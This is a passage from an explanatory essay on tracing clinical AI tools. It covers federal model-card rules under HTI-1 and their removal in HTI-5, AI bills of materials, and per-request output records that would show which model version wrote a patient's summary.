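The California Department of Justice (2026) gives a less reassuring account. It began asking hospitals about such tools in August 2022, and many replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also knew little about how vendors built their models. The department does not say how many hospitals this describes, and hospitals may have improved by the time of the 2024 survey. But the two accounts are compatible, because a hospital can measure how often a sepsis alert is right without knowing anything about the model that produced it.

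### What the model card disclosed

The federal rule, known as HTI-1, applied to vendors that wanted ONC's certification for their records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Vendors had until the end of 2024 to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These covered who developed and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, what data it was trained on, how well it performed, and how the vendor would maintain it. People usually call the resulting document a model card and compare it to a nutrition label.

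ONC explained that a vendor had to provide the attributes for any tool it supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had developed the tool. HTI-1 was weaker when a hospital itself connected an outside company's tool to its records software. ONC had proposed that the software should at least warn users when attributes from other parties were unavailable, but later dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

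A card could also have gaps. The rule, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), let vendors mark 11 of the 31 attributes as not available. These included everything about validation by outsiders, the tool's performance on a hospital's own data, and how often the developer would update it. A vendor that rented a model from a provider with no published update schedule could have said so and still complied.

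The 31 attributes on the predictive list did not include a version number, the base model, the inference host or the prompt. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a release date and revision date among the attributes carried over from older rules, but those belonged to the shorter list for tools that follow fixed medical rules.

Whether HTI-1 covered the summary button is debatable, because it applied only to tools that supported decisions by producing something like a prediction, recommendation or analysis. If it did, the records vendor's card would have named the developer, described the intended users and reported some test results. The vendor didn't know that the model provider had replaced its fine-tune on Wednesday, so it would have had no reason to edit the card. A doctor who opened the card on Thursday would still have read a description of the tool as it was on Monday.

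### Why the government is removing it

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the model card as part of HTI-5, a larger rule that would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still drops the model card. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) goes through the relevant paragraphs. Certification will no longer require vendors to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools.

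The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, the rule's general effective date according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. A few other parts of the rule take effect on 1 January. Vendors can continue to publish model cards under the rule.

The government's main argument is that hardly anyone used the cards. Its proposal stated that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with the information, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it. It also stated that there was no public evidence that the cards had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to remove a bad algorithm (quoted in Healthcare Dive, 2025). The government also objected that other technology companies working in healthcare had no such duty.

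*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1/0.07 ≈ 1,544). That figure covers all of the rule's changes, so it is not the cost of the model cards alone.

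A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model cards. The most persuasive argument came from AMIA (2026), the professional association for people who work with medical data, which said that transparency mainly helps the committees that decide which tools a hospital should buy and how staff should use them. On that view, a doctor's never opening a model card is weak evidence that the cards aren't useful.

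AMIA also considered the decision premature. The cards had existed for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop them, and AMIA asked what the agency had done to look for evidence. The vendors had already paid for the initial work, so the remaining cost was upkeep. A vendor whose models change often might answer that upkeep is the expensive part. On leaving safety to the FDA, AMIA pointed out that the FDA had just narrowed its oversight of decision-support software.

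The critics, too, had little evidence that hospital staff used the federally required disclosures. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition had also deployed its own model cards in 36 health systems. AMIA cites a survey in which 78% of physicians said it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored. These figures show that people want such information, but not that they opened the required disclosures or acted on them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often hospital staff did so.

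The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed several of the final rule's changes in a short statement that doesn't mention model cards.

ONC is probably right that the cards did little at the bedside, and they would not have explained the missing rash, but that is a reason to improve them. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes making the attributes machine-readable and using them for continuous monitoring. If the card had included a machine-readable version number, and the model provider had told the vendor about the change, the hospital's computers could have compared the number with the previous day's and alerted someone on Wednesday.

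From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises asking again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably get them, but an independent hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to read the answer. NRHA, the rural hospitals' association, told the agency that rural hospitals had already made "significant investments" to comply with HTI-1.

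### What an AI bill of materials lists

A model card describes how a tool is supposed to work, while a bill of materials lists what is inside it. The security industry has been extending its bill-of-materials formats for ordinary software to cover AI. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

Since 2023, CycloneDX has let vendors list a machine-learning model as a component, with its name, version, supplier and licence. The entry can include a hash, a short string computed from the model file that changes if anything in the file changes, so two companies can check that they have the same model by comparing hashes. It can also list the models it was derived from and include a model card describing its architecture, training data, test results and limitations. A vendor that rents access to a model can list the outside service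 instead.

SPDX added similar features in 2024. It has fields for the type of model, how its developers trained it, its energy use, and whether the model used sensitive personal information. It treats datasets as separate components, so a bill can record that a model was trained on one and tested on another.

If the records vendor filled in either format thoroughly, the hospital would learn which fine-tune of which base model the summary feature relies on. The same information would have helped the contractors who had to find Claude in their suppliers' software. Cursor's customers would also have learned about Kimi K2.5, if Cursor had chosen to fill in the ancestors field. But nearly all the AI-specific fields are optional in both formats, so a bill of materials that listed only "Composer 2, supplied by Cursor" could have been valid.

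Governments have so far asked for less information than the formats can hold. In 2021 the US government listed seven minimum elements for software, including each component's supplier, name and version and its relationship to other components. In August 2025 the cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding a hash, the licence, the tool that produced the component list, and the stage of development at which it did so. None of these additions would reveal a prompt or a fine-tune's training data. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision of bills of materials for AI the same year, and the House committees that investigated Cursor have since recommended an AI bill of materials.

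The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by making bills of materials compulsory for many software products from December 2027, but they need to list only top-level dependencies. In the invented appointment software, the bill would have to include the letter toolkit but not Log4j, which was two levels below it. A hospital's records vendor could similarly list the service it rents and omit the base model behind it.

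Voluntary documentation of AI models is patchy. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloadable models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A hospital would probably most want the sections on limitations and evaluation. Since these cards cover models that anyone can download and inspect, documentation for closed models inside commercial products is probably no better, unless a customer or a law requires it.

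### What ran for one patient

Even a complete bill of materials lists only what could have run. Suppose the summary feature can use the old fine-tune, the new one, or a smaller backup model when the servers are busy. The bill would list all three, and it would be the same on Monday and Thursday even if a different model ran each day. To find out which model wrote the pneumonia patient's summary, the hospital needs an output record.

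Here is what the record for Thursday's summary might contain. The details are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | 48213-K, Thursday, 14:07:32 | Records vendor |
| Model identifier requested | clinical-summary | Records vendor |
| Base model | Version 4.2, hash 9c1f… | Model provider |
| Fine-tune that ran | Build 12, hash e07a… | Model provider, confirmed by the inference host |
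| Server and its software | Group B, release 3.8 | Inference host |
| Provider's or host's added prompt | None | Model provider and inference host |
| Vendor's prompt | Hash 51bd… | Records vendor |
| Hospital's prompt | Hash 7a2e… | Records vendor; the hospital can check it |
| Retrieved passages | 14 passages by document number and revision, with scores; clinic letter 0.65 | Records vendor |
| Score threshold | 0.6 | Records vendor |
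| Settings | Temperature 0.2, maximum 400 tokens | Records vendor; the host reports any it changed |
| Summary produced | Hash c83d… | Records vendor |
| What happened to it | Accepted without changes, 14:09:10 | Hospital, through the vendor's software |

Monday's record for the same patient would show build 11 of the fine-tune but otherwise much the same entries, apart from any new documents in her chart. An engineer could see within minutes that the model had changed and both prompts had not. The record also shows that the clinic's letter reached the model, which rules out a fault in the search. If the vendor had also raised its threshold to 0.7 on Wednesday, the letter would be missing from the list and the engineer would know to look at both changes.

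To find out whether build 12 caused the omission, someone would still have to run the old and new versions several times on the same request, but they would know exactly what to run.

The record would help even more with the five days of faulty summaries already in other patients' notes. The hospital could search for every summary build 12 wrote and recheck those. Without records, it has to recheck every summary from that week or guess which ones are faulty.

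The last row matters because a record of what people did with an output can reveal a bad tool before anyone examines the model. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from Medicare's trial of AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests the AI had not. The public knows this because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to get them.

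Parts of an output record already exist. Hospitals' records software logs who opens a patient's chart, and many AI services return a request number and the model version's name with each answer. Software often discards that number and name. Facchini's audit program did so in 2025, although one more line of code would have saved them and settled whether the answers came from gpt-4.1.

No single company can fill in the whole table. The records vendor could supply eight or nine of the 13 rows itself and would be the natural company to assemble the rest. To do that, it needs the host and the provider to return their entries with the text, marked with the same request number. The hospital would still have to trust all three to report truthfully, unless the host's hardware attested which model it had loaded.

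### Objections to keeping such records

Vendors have a reasonable interest in keeping their prompts secret, and the hashes protect it. If the vendor edits its prompt, the hash changes, so the hospital can tell that the prompt was edited without being able to read either version. In a lawsuit, the vendor can show the text to a court or an independent expert, who computes its hash and checks it against the record. The vendor therefore can't write a more careful prompt afterwards and claim it was in use all along.

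Someone could work out a short prompt from its hash by hashing likely guesses until one matched, so the vendor should mix a secret random value into the text first and keep that value for later checks. A more serious weakness is that a hash is useless if the vendor deletes the original prompt. A contract would have to require the vendor to keep every version for as long as the hospital keeps the records. Even then, the hospital could not tell from the hash whether a change was a corrected comma or a new instruction to leave out old allergies.

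To protect patient privacy, the record above lists passages by document number and revision, so their text stays in the medical chart. A full copy of every request would give companies a second chart they don't need. The host and the provider keep only the request number, the model's version and the state of their servers, which no one could connect to a patient without access to the hospital's records. The host could then delete the text of the request immediately, as many hospitals would want, without destroying the evidence of what ran. This works only if the records software keeps old revisions, because a clinic may later correct its letter.

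These records would take up too little space for storage to be a strong objection to keeping them. At 5 kilobytes per record, Epic's roughly 16 million monthly chart summaries would need 80 gigabytes a month, less than many phones hold. Keeping the full text of every request, at perhaps 200 kilobytes each, would take about 3.2 terabytes a month, which fits on one large hard drive. The prompts add almost nothing because the vendor has to store each version only once.

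The main expenses are engineering work and keeping old models available to run. Engineers at several companies would have to agree on which fields to record and change their software to pass them along. Rerunning an old request also requires the old model, and a provider may be willing to store a retired model's weights but not to reserve costly chips for occasional investigations. If nobody can run the model anymore, a record of which model was used still helps find affected patients but is less useful for establishing why the model failed.

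An output record can keep up with frequent model updates because the software writes a new one, including the model version, each time the model runs. Frequent updates make these records more valuable, since nobody could reconstruct the version from memory. The common complaint that frequent updates make documentation hopeless is fair for a bill of materials. If a company releases a new checkpoint several times a day, as Cursor did, a list made in the morning is out of date by the afternoon.

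Short-lived builds create a problem for alignment guarantees. If a build existed for only six hours, the record may prove that it wrote a particular summary, but the provider may have no safety results for that build. The hospital would at least know that the guarantee it was relying on described another version. An agent that calls several models during one task makes the record longer, because each call needs its own entry, and a fault may come from an early call whose output nobody saw.

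No doctor would read an output record before treating a patient, which is also ONC's complaint about model cards, but doctors don't need to. The records would be read by people investigating a mistake, and most would never be read at all. That makes their benefit hard to demonstrate in advance and gives a vendor little reason to pay for records that may one day show it was at fault.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems, the Act doesn't require the log to include the model's version or the prompts. Six months would be long enough for the hospital to find five days of faulty summaries, but the rejected applicant who sues after two years could find that the vendor had lawfully deleted the only record of which model scored her.
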